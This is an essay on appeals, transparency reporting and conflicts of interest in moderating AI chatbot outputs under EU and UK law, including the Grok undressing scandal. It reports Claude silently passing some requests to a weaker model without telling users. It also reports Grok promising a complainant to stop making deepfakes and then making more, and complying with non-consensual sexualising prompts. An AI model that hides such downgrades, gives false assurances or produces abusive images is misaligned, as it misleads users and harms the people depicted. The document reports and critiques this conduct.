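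A win, whether by default or after a full review, may change nothing, because the platform can ignore it. In March 2026 a media charity disputed a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The Centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports how often platforms comply with another body, User Rights, where some of these researchers work. By one of User Rights' two measures, TikTok ended up treating the content as the body recommended in close to 90% of cases, and Meta did so in about 13%. Husovec expected the fees to push platforms towards better decisions, and in his laboratory experiment with Fiala they did. Meta's record suggests that the fees are not yet large enough to matter to a company of its size.

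Appeals Centre Europe can't tell someone whether an output was lawful, because it decides whether platforms followed their own policies and turns away disputes about illegal content. It also doesn't cover any AI developer's chatbot. An independent body could hear disputes about a chatbot's outputs under Article 21 if the service counted as a platform, but it would need lawyers for each country's law, and the developer would have to send it the prompt, the output and the rule.

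### The downgrade that users couldn't see

Every remedy discussed so far depends on the user knowing that the company has acted, but in June 2026 some users of Anthropic's newest model had no way to know.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. The card disclosed that the system would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. AI researchers objected loudly. The next day Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that software developers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson said, and the company apologised.

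Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which is meant to stop competitors and foreign adversaries from using its models to catch up, not to prevent unlawful output. But a developer could handle suspected defamation or hate speech in the same way, with the same effect on appeals. A researcher who received a poor answer would blame the model, or her own prompt, and try again. She wouldn't appeal, because she wouldn't know that a decision had been made. A company that hid all its restrictions would receive no appeals, so the fact that it had never lost one wouldn't show that its restrictions were justified.

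Anthropic deserves credit for telling the public, in the system card, that downgrades would happen. This disclosure started an argument about the policy, but individual users still couldn't tell whether a particular answer had come from the weaker model.

Article 17 might forbid such secrecy if it applied to chats. Husovec classes deliberately slowing someone's service as a restriction that requires reasons, and swapping in a weaker model is hard to distinguish from that. Until a court or regulator says that chats are covered, users depend on developers to tell them voluntarily.

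### An appeal for a blocked output

Developers are legally free to design an appeal for refusals, and it can be useful without resembling a court. In the earlier example, a crude filter blocks the lawful request "Remove her coat". Suppose a user typed it about a photograph of his sister.

The refusal should carry a short code that identifies the rule, with a sentence in plain language:

> Our filter flagged your request under code P-14 because it appeared to ask us to undress a real person. The filter checked only your words, not a finished picture. You can ask for a second review.

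The user can use the code to see what to dispute, and the company can use it to find which rule to examine. In the message, the company should also say whether it considers the request unlawful or only against its policy. Most refusals are for policy reasons, and the people who receive them shouldn't be left thinking they attempted a crime.

Pressing the button should save the prompt, the photograph and the version of the rule, and let the user add a sentence of explanation. That sentence can help get a decision reversed. Eder and colleagues report that 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights ended early because the platform reversed its decision at the start of the proceedings, when it sees the user's explanation. The share was above half at one platform and around 2% at another, so it depends heavily on whether anybody reads the explanation.

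A different system or person must then decide, because running the same classifier on the same words will normally produce the same score. In the coat example, the second system could generate the edit, keep it hidden, and check whether it shows more of the woman's intimate parts than the original. Human reviewers, like the lawyers who label a test sample, should not see the first system's decision until they have made their own.

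Deadlines and reviewers should vary with what could go wrong. These are suggestions, and no law requires them:

| What the user appeals | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary edit or piece of text | A second model, then a person if the user persists | One minute, then two days | Deliver the output |
| A realistic nude edit | A person, who needs proof of consent from the person depicted | Seven days | Keep the block |
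| A suspected child abuse image | A specialist, who can correct the rule or the account but never release the image | Seven days | Keep the block |
| An account ban | A person | Seven days | Restore the account, unless someone could be in danger |

The last step, correcting the rule, brings most of the benefit. Suppose a filter on the phrase "remove her" wrongly blocks 400 requests a day and 1% of those users appeal. Granting their appeals helps four people. Changing the filter to allow requests to remove coats, hats and sunglasses helps all 400, including those who didn't appeal. The company should first test the changed rule on a sample of recent requests to check that it doesn't let through a new kind of undressing request.

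### Cost, volume and evasion

Hearing appeals might take only a small staff, which would answer the objection that no company can hear appeals against millions of refusals. With its higher threshold, the invented service blocks 17,990 requests a day. If users appealed 3.5% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's banned users appeal their bans, it would receive about 630 appeals a day. At 204 seconds each, a median time from the German reporting experiment, five people working eight-hour days could decide them all. If a second model settled four in five appeals, one person could decide the rest.

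A convenient button would attract more appeals than a form behind a login page. At a 30% appeal rate, the service would get about 5,400 appeals a day and need 38 reviewers, or eight with the second model's help. That is a real expense for a small developer, but checking every borderline request before delivery would take 650 people and cost far more. A developer that can't afford eight reviewers has a strong reason to raise its threshold for the less harmful categories, which would reduce both wrongful blocks and appeals.

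Some people will also file large numbers of worthless appeals. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who often files manifestly unfounded ones, after first warning them. YouTube did this about 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count. A developer can do the same, though it should be slower to suspend someone for losing appeals if its reviewers are found to be wrong fairly often.

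Evasion is a more serious worry. An abuser can learn from a reason code which rule stopped him, and an appeal gives him another chance to get past it. But anyone can already find a filter's limits by rewording a request and seeing what happens, so the code reveals less than one might fear. The company can name the rule without disclosing the score, the threshold or the words that triggered the block, and it can use vaguer codes for requests involving weapons or child abuse.

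A developer can estimate how much harm appeals would prevent and cause. Of the 17,990 requests blocked each day, 8,000 are unlawful and 9,990 are lawful. Suppose 3.5% of each group appeal, and the second review releases 90% of the lawful requests and 5% of the unlawful ones. About 315 people a day would then get lawful outputs that had been wrongly blocked, and 14 unlawful outputs would be released. Using the earlier figures for harm to society, 10 for a wrongful block and 90 for a miss, the appeals would prevent 3,150 in harm and cause 1,260, before counting the reviewers' pay.

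Abusers might well appeal more often than honest users. At these figures, they would have to appeal two and a half times as often before the harm equalled the benefit, even without counting the gains from correcting the rule. With the weights suggested for child abuse imagery, 1 and 999, the same appeals would produce a benefit of 315 and a harm of almost 14,000. An appeal in that category should therefore never release the image, however persuasive the user's explanation. It can still restore the account of a parent whose holiday photograph the classifier wrongly flagged.

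## Publishing decisions so that outsiders can check them

Usually only the user and the company learn how an appeal ended. To check whether the company generally decides correctly, a regulator or researcher needs a public record of its decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act created two such records, both designed for platforms.

The first record is the Transparency Database, which the European Commission launched in September 2023. Whenever an online platform sends a user a statement of reasons, it must also file a copy there, with personal data removed. This duty applied first to the largest platforms and has covered the others since February 2024 (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024). The second record is the transparency report, in which a company periodically publishes totals for complaints, restrictions and appeals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024)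 gave these reports a common template.

The table compares what each record contains with what an outsider would need.

| What an outsider needs to know | Transparency Database | Transparency reports |
|---|---|---|
| The law or company rule applied | Yes, for each decision | Totals by category |
| The country | Where the restriction applies | Mainly for government orders |
| Whether a person or a machine decided | Yes, for detection and decision separately | Totals |
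| The error rate | No | The company's own figures |
| Appeals and their outcomes | No | Totals |
| The content itself | No | No |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Database's daily files are also public for just 18 months. After that, only summary statistics stay available. A researcher who starts work in December 2026 cannot download files from before June 2025.

### Law or company terms?

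For each decision in the Database, a platform must state whether the content was illegal or broke the company's terms. If it says the content was illegal, it must name the law and explain how the content broke it. If it cites its terms, the European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the field for saying that the content was also illegal as optional.

Platforms nearly always base their decisions on their terms of service, which were the grounds for 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements that eight social networks filed for the second half of that year. Just over a hundred of TikTok's 169 million statements were for illegal content that it had acted on without a complaint. LinkedIn and Pinterest say that when content breaks both the law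 and their policies, they file it under their policies. Only Snapchat regularly used the optional field for marking a terms-based decision as also involving illegal content, which it did for 28.9% of its terms-based decisions.

Platforms also often don't specify which term the user broke. According to Trujillo and colleagues, researchers noticed this soon after the Database opened. It was still a problem a year later, when *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.58 billion decisions from around the 2024 European election.

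The 99% figure doesn't fit every source. Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* notes that Google's transparency reports for the second half of 2025 list 2.7 billion measures that the company took on its own initiative against illegal content. The services in his table took about 4.3 billion own-initiative measures under company terms, so measures against illegal content would make up nearly 40% of the combined total. Maynard doesn't say which Google services the 2.7 billion came from. If many applied to search results, that would explain the difference, because search engines don't file in the Database.

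When a company cites its own terms as the reason for a removal, outsiders can't review any legal judgment behind it. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts under its rule against hateful conduct, and 300 of them are criminal incitement. The Database records 1,000 breaches of terms. An outsider can't tell which posts the company thought were criminal, which country's law it had in mind, or whether a court would agree. The other 700 may be lawful posts that the company removed for fear of liability, but they count as correct decisions under its terms, so the figures don't reveal over-removal.

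Companies can fairly reply that they usually made no legal judgment, because they had already decided the matter under their own terms. If the optional field became a compulsory yes or no, moderators would guess, and would wrongly label some users' posts as criminal. A better option is to make the field compulsory but allow the answer "not assessed", so that regulators could at least see how rarely a company considers the law.

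### Two counts of the same decisions

The Database and the transparency reports should roughly agree, since they describe the same decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared them for the second half of 2025. The table covers decisions that the networks made under company terms and on their own initiative, meaning without a government order or a formal notice of illegal content.

| Network | Database | Transparency report | Report figure divided by Database figure |
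|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 29 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | About 180 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | – |

Some of these differences may have legitimate explanations. One statement of reasons can cover several restrictions that the report counts separately. Platforms also don't have to send statements about deceptive bulk advertising, which might explain part of YouTube's gap. But neither seems likely to explain why X, which reported almost 21 million decisions under its terms, filed none of them in the Database.

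The two records can also give opposite impressions of how a company works. In the Database, 72% of Snapchat's decisions followed a notice of illegal content, about 1.76 million in all. Snapchat's transparency report lists 2,961 such actions, a tiny fraction of its total.

Even published reports can change. Maynard gives Snapchat's own-initiative total as 11.3 million, while Trujillo and colleagues give 19.8 million, although their figures for the other networks in the table agree closely. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) came out about a month after the first version, so the two analyses may have used different versions. Trujillo and colleagues suggest registering a digital fingerprint of each file so that researchers can check that they are using the same one.

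It is just as hard to find out how much of the work machines do. In August 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* page listed 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms over six months, 42% of them fully automated. That average mostly reflects a few companies. In the second half of 2025, Google Shopping alone supplied about 60% of all statements, by Maynard's figures. Among the social networks, TikTok classed 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while X classed almost none that way. Trujillo and colleagues find X's figure implausible because nearly all its decisions came on the day the user posted the content.

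The template for the reports adds to the confusion because one column's heading doesn't match its instructions. The heading covers measures taken after solely automated *detection*, but the instructions cover measures taken solely by automated means. A post that software finds and a person removes fits the heading but not the instructions. This could explain why Facebook reports extensive automation but marks none of its Database entries as fully automated. It doesn't explain Pinterest's figures. Pinterest reports that more than 99% of its measures were solely automated, but its Database entries show that software detected fewer than 1% of the items.

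The Database isn't a reliable source on AI-generated content either. X applied the Database's "synthetic media" label to almost all of its about 218,000 statements, while TikTok never used it. A researcher who took the labels literally would conclude that almost everything X removes is synthetic and that TikTok removes no synthetic material.

### What AI companies report under the Act

The public record contains much less about chatbots. Only online platforms file in the Database, and the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Restrictions on custom GPTs in OpenAI's public store may still belong in the Database, because the store probably counts as a platform, but answers in private chats probably don't. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) illustrates how narrow the designation is with an example about elections. The Digital Services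 Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for.

OpenAI and Anthropic do publish transparency reports:

| Report | Services covered | Does it count the model's refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, the Developer Forum and the video generator Sora 1 | The cover letter doesn't mention them |
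| Anthropic, May–December 2025 | The parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic considers within the Act | The overview describes trained-in safeguards separately from the moderation it reports |

The report therefore may not count everything ChatGPT declines to do, even though it lists ChatGPT as a service. The invented service that wrongly blocks 9,990 lawful requests a day could publish a report in this form without disclosing any of them. Anthropic acknowledges that the EU's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Its overview mentions action against accounts and blocked web addresses in search, but doesn't list the features that the company thinks the Act covers.

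OpenAI counts each action separately in the figures it does publish, and one item can lead to several actions, so the number of actions can exceed the number of items. It lists complaints under the category the complainant chose, so a defamation complaint stays under defamation even if OpenAI removes the item as harassment. The table of complaints therefore doesn't show how often OpenAI agrees that something is defamatory.

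Published response times can also mislead. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. If one subcategory has 1,000 complaints and a median of one hour, and another has two complaints and a median of 99 hours, the published figure is 50 hours, although OpenAI handled nearly all the complaints far faster.

OpenAI received no orders from EU governments to act against illegal content in 2025, so it made every decision in its report without such an order.

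### Child-safety referrals

The closest thing to a public count of AI companies' legal judgments is the number of reports they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for suspected child sexual exploitation. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material when they find it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for the first half of 2026.

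These totals don't show how many unlawful images OpenAI's models produced. OpenAI scans pictures and videos that users upload, and its page doesn't separate uploads from generated images or from written requests. The page also omits which service each report came from and how many requests the models refused.

Anthropic breaks down its 15,079 reports from the same period by source. Of these, 12,614 (about 84%) came from matching files against the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned other conduct such as grooming. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. Because most of the reports concerned images that were already known, and Anthropic says its tools look for material that users upload, outsiders may learn a good deal from the reports about Claude's users but very little about what Claude generates.

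OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports as Anthropic. The companies differ in how many users they have, what their products do and how they search for abuse, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's systems are more dangerous or that OpenAI is more vigilant.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it described only fingerprint matching, and 5,005 in the second half, when it also mentioned classifiers. In early 2026 it switched to counting reports instead of pieces of content, and the total was 15,079. The apparent 25-fold rise may reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or the new unit.

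A referral also records a suspicion, not a court finding. Neither company's page shows how many referrals NCMEC or the police confirmed, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

### How accuracy figures mislead

Large platforms include error rates in their transparency reports. YouTube reported 98.92% accuracy for its automated moderation of users' content but only 0.15% recall, which means the system missed more than 99.8% of the violations in the test.

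Anyone can check which items such figures describe. Let v be the share of tested items that broke the rules, P the precision and R the recall. Then:

*1 − accuracy = v × (1 − 2R + R/P)*

The bracketed term is the number of misses and wrongful blocks for each item that broke the rules. Solving for v gives the table's last column. The other columns are the companies' own overall figures, as Trujillo and colleagues list them.

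| Network | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, without advertisements | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | More than 100% |

If YouTube's three figures come from the same test, about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules and the system caught 16 of them. A system that removed nothing would also have been about 98.9% accurate, so accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a system detects rare offences.

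It is hard to believe that 96% of what people post on TikTok breaks its rules. The company may have tested its software mainly on items the software had already flagged, in which case its recall of 93.8% doesn't count the violations the software never flagged. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one set of items. The company may have averaged them across countries or taken them from different tests. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the companies.

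Accuracy figures also depend on who decides the right answers. If a company's own moderators label the test items, the figure measures how often the software agrees with them, and they may be applying a policy much broader than the law. The figure can look even better if the company counts a decision as wrong only when an appeal succeeds. By that definition, 99.9% of Anthropic's account bans in late 2025 would count as correct.

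OpenAI's figure is even harder to use. In its report for 2024, the company said that a new version of its moderation model was 42% better by "area under precision recall curve" in an internal test. This measure combines precision and recall across all thresholds, with a maximum score of 1. A 42% gain could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.70 to 0.99, and readers could not learn from either result how often the system is wrong at the threshold OpenAI uses.

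### A record that someone could check

Developers don't need to publish every refusal. Private prompts could identify people, and millions of separate entries would be of little use to most readers. A summary for each offence and country would be more useful. For fake nudes in Britain, with invented figures, it might read:

> From January to June, 100,000 requests were refused, 99,200 of them by software alone. The refusals were made under version 7 of the worldwide policy on nude edits. The related law is the offence of creating or requesting a purported intimate image. Two outside lawyers reviewed a random sample of 1,000 refusals and labelled the requested output unlawful in 62% of cases, lawful in 8%, and impossible to tell in 30%. Of the 2,500 appeals decided, 300 led to a reversal.

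A reader could calculate that the reversal rate was 12% and that between 8% and 38% of the refusals were wrongful, before allowing for sampling error. The developer would also need to publish a similar sample of delivered outputs.

An independent auditor still has to check that the summary is true, using a random sample that the auditor, not the developer, draws from the developer's complete logs. For each item, the auditor must see the prompt, enough of the conversation to understand the request, any uploaded file, any output, the classifier's score, the threshold and the version of the rule then in force. The auditor also needs the instructions given to the people who labelled the developer's own test.

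From January 2027, the largest-service rules will open part of ChatGPT to outside scrutiny. OpenAI will have to commission independent audits, and approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks and the company's measures against them. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That won't help much with unlawful outputs, because most answers are visible only to the person who asked. It is unsettled whether approved researchers will be able to study private chats.

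KPMG compared the 2024–25 audit reports under the Act and found that 43% gave a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly about decisions on their complaints and how to challenge those decisions. But a company can meet this duty and still misjudge what is lawful, so auditors also need to test the judgments themselves.

Private chats require extra protection. Researchers could work inside a secure system that removes names and blocks file copying, though a photograph or an unusual story may still identify someone. Ordinary researchers can't lawfully inspect child abuse images, so the developer could leave any inspection to people with legal authority to see them. It could also publish how many of its referrals NCMEC or the police confirmed, if they share that information with the company.

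## Conflicts of interest and who else could decide

Even a good auditor arrives after one company has sold the feature, written the rule, run the classifier, measured its errors and heard the appeals. The company can gain or lose money at each step. The best-documented example is xAI, which did all of this for its chatbot Grok in the winter of 2025–26.

### Grok on X

xAI owned the social network X as well as Grok. In late December 2025 it built image editing into X, and anyone with an account could then ask Grok to alter a photograph and get the result as a public reply. Requests surged after 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine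 days before.

The three journalists used AI models to examine 525,000 of these images, checked some by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH, the campaign group that tested OpenAI's reporting form, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65% of the total, or about 3 million, were sexualised, including images of men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total, though sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

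None of these figures is a count of unlawful images. CCDH included people in swimwear, and a bikini edit of an adult appears to fall outside the EU's ban on nudification systems. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than CCDH's own category. Many of them may well have been illegal, but CCDH did not assess them against any country's law.

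X first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but critics accused the company of charging for abuse.

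On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. The Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reports that X also promised to block such images wherever they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users of Grok's separate app and website could still make sexual images in private.

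Nine reporters tested the new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and found that Grok sometimes made sexualised images even when they said the person shown did not consent. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that in these tests Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) at first and 29 of 43 (67%) in a later round, a drop that could be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

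### Two investigations without a decision

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It did not investigate xAI over the same kind of image. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service because of the gap in the Online Safety Act for private chatbots. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks for pornography. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into both companies.

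Ministers can now extend the Online Safety Act to private chatbots. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, warns against simply applying the existing duties, which Parliament wrote to limit the spread of content. Those duties could push chatbot companies to monitor private conversations and force sites that host open models to test each model for possible illegality.

The EU's investigation began on 26 January. It mainly covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before adding it, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts.

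In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. After X fixed the problem, Ofcom set aside the child-protection duties without making findings. It had not yet decided whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. The EU case was also undecided in early December.

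X changed its rule 16 days after the feature's launch, while two regulators had not decided after almost 11 months. But the regulators may have caused the change. X restricted the feature three days after Ofcom first contacted it, and again two days after the formal investigation began. Bad publicity was growing at the same time, so it's impossible to separate its effect from that of the regulators.

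### How each role affects the decision

| The company's role | Reason to block too much | Reason to block too little |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the feature | A scandal may drive away customers | Permissive features attract users and publicity |
| Writes the rule | Fines, or a government that dislikes some kinds of speech | Demand for material that competitors refuse to make |
| Runs the classifier | Automatic blocks cost less than human review | Safeguards need staff and can delay a launch |
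| Measures the errors | Nobody fines it for wrongful blocks it hasn't counted | Misses it has counted can become evidence against it |
| Hears complaints and appeals | Removing an item is cheaper than investigating it | Ignoring a complaint is cheaper still |

The evidence about sales comes mainly from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, for which Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin spoke to more than half a dozen former employees, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Musk had been promoting "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December.

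The app grew despite the scandal, but undressing requests may not have caused that rise, since news coverage alone could have made people curious. Vergnolle links to a March report in *Le Monde* that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, but their suspicion is weak evidence of his motive.

There is better evidence that commercial aims influenced the rules. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI originally told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data, so the chatbot would not learn to produce it, but had changed that policy by summer 2025. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. Musk says that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" sometimes causes bugs, which the company fixes at once.

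Governments can influence companies' rules too. Musk described Grok's operating principle as obeying the laws of each country or state, which would make it only as permissive as the local government allows. Facebook agreed in 2020 to block more anti-government posts in Vietnam after state-owned telecoms companies slowed its service there, according to people at the company.

xAI spent little on safety staff. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, Siddiqui and colleagues report, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Herald Business gives a figure of about six for the end of the year. The team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, so these numbers don't show how many people worked on image filters. But X's filters had an obvious weakness. They caught child abuse material mainly by matching it against known images, and a newly edited picture would not match.

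X also had a reason not to look for risks. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports X had produced under the Digital Services Act and found no mention of Grok. In one, X called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The editing feature was new in December, but the problem was older. A post from June 2025 about Grok's undressing of women got more than 27 million views.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who is suing over sexual deepfakes of herself, said Grok replied to her complaint that it would stop making the images, then made more. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* quotes the interview. A chatbot can write a promise without anyone at the company seeing the complaint or changing a filter. X was also slow to remove public images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still up, according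 to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

Disorganisation, rather than greed, could explain some of this. X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the tools might produce illegal images, but had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. A company that profits from a feature has less reason to sort out such confusion before launch.

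### Too much and too little at once

In the earlier cost formula, fines lower the blocking threshold and revenue raises it. Fines may matter more in one part of a product and revenue in another. X applied its strictest rule, that of 14 January, to Grok's public account, where journalists and regulators could most easily see the results. The rule stopped a woman from asking the account to put her in a bikini, even though that edit would usually be lawful. Users of the private app could still make sexual images of other people.

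Advertising creates a similar split because the company earns money directly from the content it judges. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram received billions of views in the EU. The Commission provisionally found that Meta did not assess the risk properly or do enough to reduce it, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the findings. Nobody pays Meta to show an ordinary political post, so the company loses much less by removing one.

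### What companies do better

Outsiders could not have judged Grok's output one item at a time, because it posted more than five images a second. At ten minutes per image, a judge would need 300,000 hours, or about 167 years of full-time work, to review the 1.8 million images in the lower estimate. Only software inside the service can act before an image appears.

The developer also knows more than an outsider, because it can see whether a user has tried the same request in 20 different wordings. It can change the model, the filter or the interface, whereas a court order to remove one picture does not stop the system from making another.

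Concern for reputation can also work. The three competitors that refused Reuters' requests had evidently decided that such pictures weren't worth having, and their refusals show that the problem was technically manageable. But it protects people only when customers, staff or advertisers object, so it does little for an unpopular person whom most users are happy to see humiliated.

Leaving individual decisions to companies also keeps officials from ruling on each citizen's speech, which is a good political reason to do it. Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* reports that Ofcom has said it "is not a censor" and doesn't tell platforms which posts to remove. It judges whether a company's precautions are adequate, although a strict enough view of "adequate" could have much the same effect as ruling on individual posts.

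### Remedies inside the company

A company can reduce these conflicts by separating the people who judge outputs from those responsible for growth. X already had safety teams, but managers ignored their warnings, so a safety team should also have the power to delay a launch. Its pay and budget should not depend on how many people use the feature. Even then, the chief executive can overrule both teams.

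Outside lawyers could label the test samples, which would make it harder for the company to hide its mistakes by labelling them as correct. The lawyers would still depend on the company for the sample and, if it hired them directly, for their next contract. It would be better for a regulator to choose the lawyers from an approved list and charge the company. Outside labelling also wouldn't fix a bad rule if the lawyers were told only to apply it.

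An independent audit can examine the whole process, but the company may still decide what that process includes. X's risk reports did not assess Grok. Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok was either part of X or a related system. She wants the European Commission to stop platforms from leaving out integrated services at will. Regulators can also run their own tests. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March 2026 using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Such tests don't rely on the company's data, but a few test accounts will not find rare failures.

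Publishing the rules is the easiest remedy. Because X had announced what Grok would no longer do, reporters could check whether it had stopped. X's promise to block images "where it's illegal" was harder to test because X did not publish its reading of each country's law. A rule should be specific enough that an outsider can predict how the model will respond to an ordinary request.

Regulators should also be careful about which promises they accept, because the speed of reviews is easy to measure and to improve without making better decisions. In a separate case, X promised to improve how it handles terrorist and hateful posts in Britain. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that X's first quarterly report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still doubted how effectively X was removing illegal content.

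### Other possible deciders

All of these remedies leave the company in charge. The table gives a rough comparison with the alternatives.

| Decider | Speed | Accuracy | Legitimacy | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Seconds to days | Good on what an image shows, poor on consent and truth | Weak, because it judges its own product | New child abuse images, nude edits, urgent threats |
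| Court | Days to years | Best, because it can hear both sides | Strong | Defamation, disputed political speech, copyright exceptions |
| Trusted flagger | Hours to days | Good in its own field, but it may hear only one side | Moderate, if a public body can remove it | Hate speech, terrorist material, organised abuse |
| Official list | Seconds, once it includes the item | Good for copies, but one mistake affects every company | Depends on who keeps it and who can appeal | Known child abuse images and known intimate images |

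### Courts first

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court made the best-known argument for having courts decide first what is unlawful. Under Indian law, a host lost its legal protection if it had "actual knowledge" of unlawful content and did not remove it. The judges held that only a court order or an official government notice creates this knowledge. They rejected private complaints as a basis for it because companies such as Google and Facebook could not be expected to decide which of millions of removal requests were legitimate.

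This protects lawful speech from complainants but protects it less from the state, because an official notice counts as much as a court order. India's government later built a portal called Sahyog, through which officials send removal notices to companies. X argued that the portal bypassed the safeguards in India's separate law on blocking websites. The Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge in September 2025.

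Brazil left the decision more fully to courts. Under Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order. The law made an exception for nude or sexual images published without consent, which the platform had to remove when the person shown complained. Copyright had separate rules.

In June 2025, eight of the eleven judges on Brazil's Supreme Court held that Article 19 gave too little protection to people's rights. They replaced the single rule with several:

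| Content | Under the 2014 law | After the 2025 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation and other offences against honour | Court order | Still a court order, though the platform may act on a complaint |
| Intimate images published without consent | Complaint from the person shown | Complaint |
| Most other unlawful posts | Court order | Complaint |
| Paid advertisements and posts spread by bots | Court order | Liability presumed, unless the platform shows it acted diligently and promptly |
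| Mass circulation of the gravest material, such as child sexual abuse or terrorism | Generally a court order | Liability for a systemic failure to prevent it, even without a complaint |

The court also kept Article 19 for private messages, and held that once a judge has found a post unlawful, platforms must remove copies when notified, without a new order. The new rules are much better than the old one at matching each offence to whoever should decide it. They leave defamation to judges, because the truth is often in dispute, and put the most pressure on companies when those companies are paid for the content.

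Neither country's rule applies straightforwardly to AI, because a developer whose model wrote the text might not count as a host. A legislature that wanted courts to decide first whether AI outputs are unlawful would probably have to say so.

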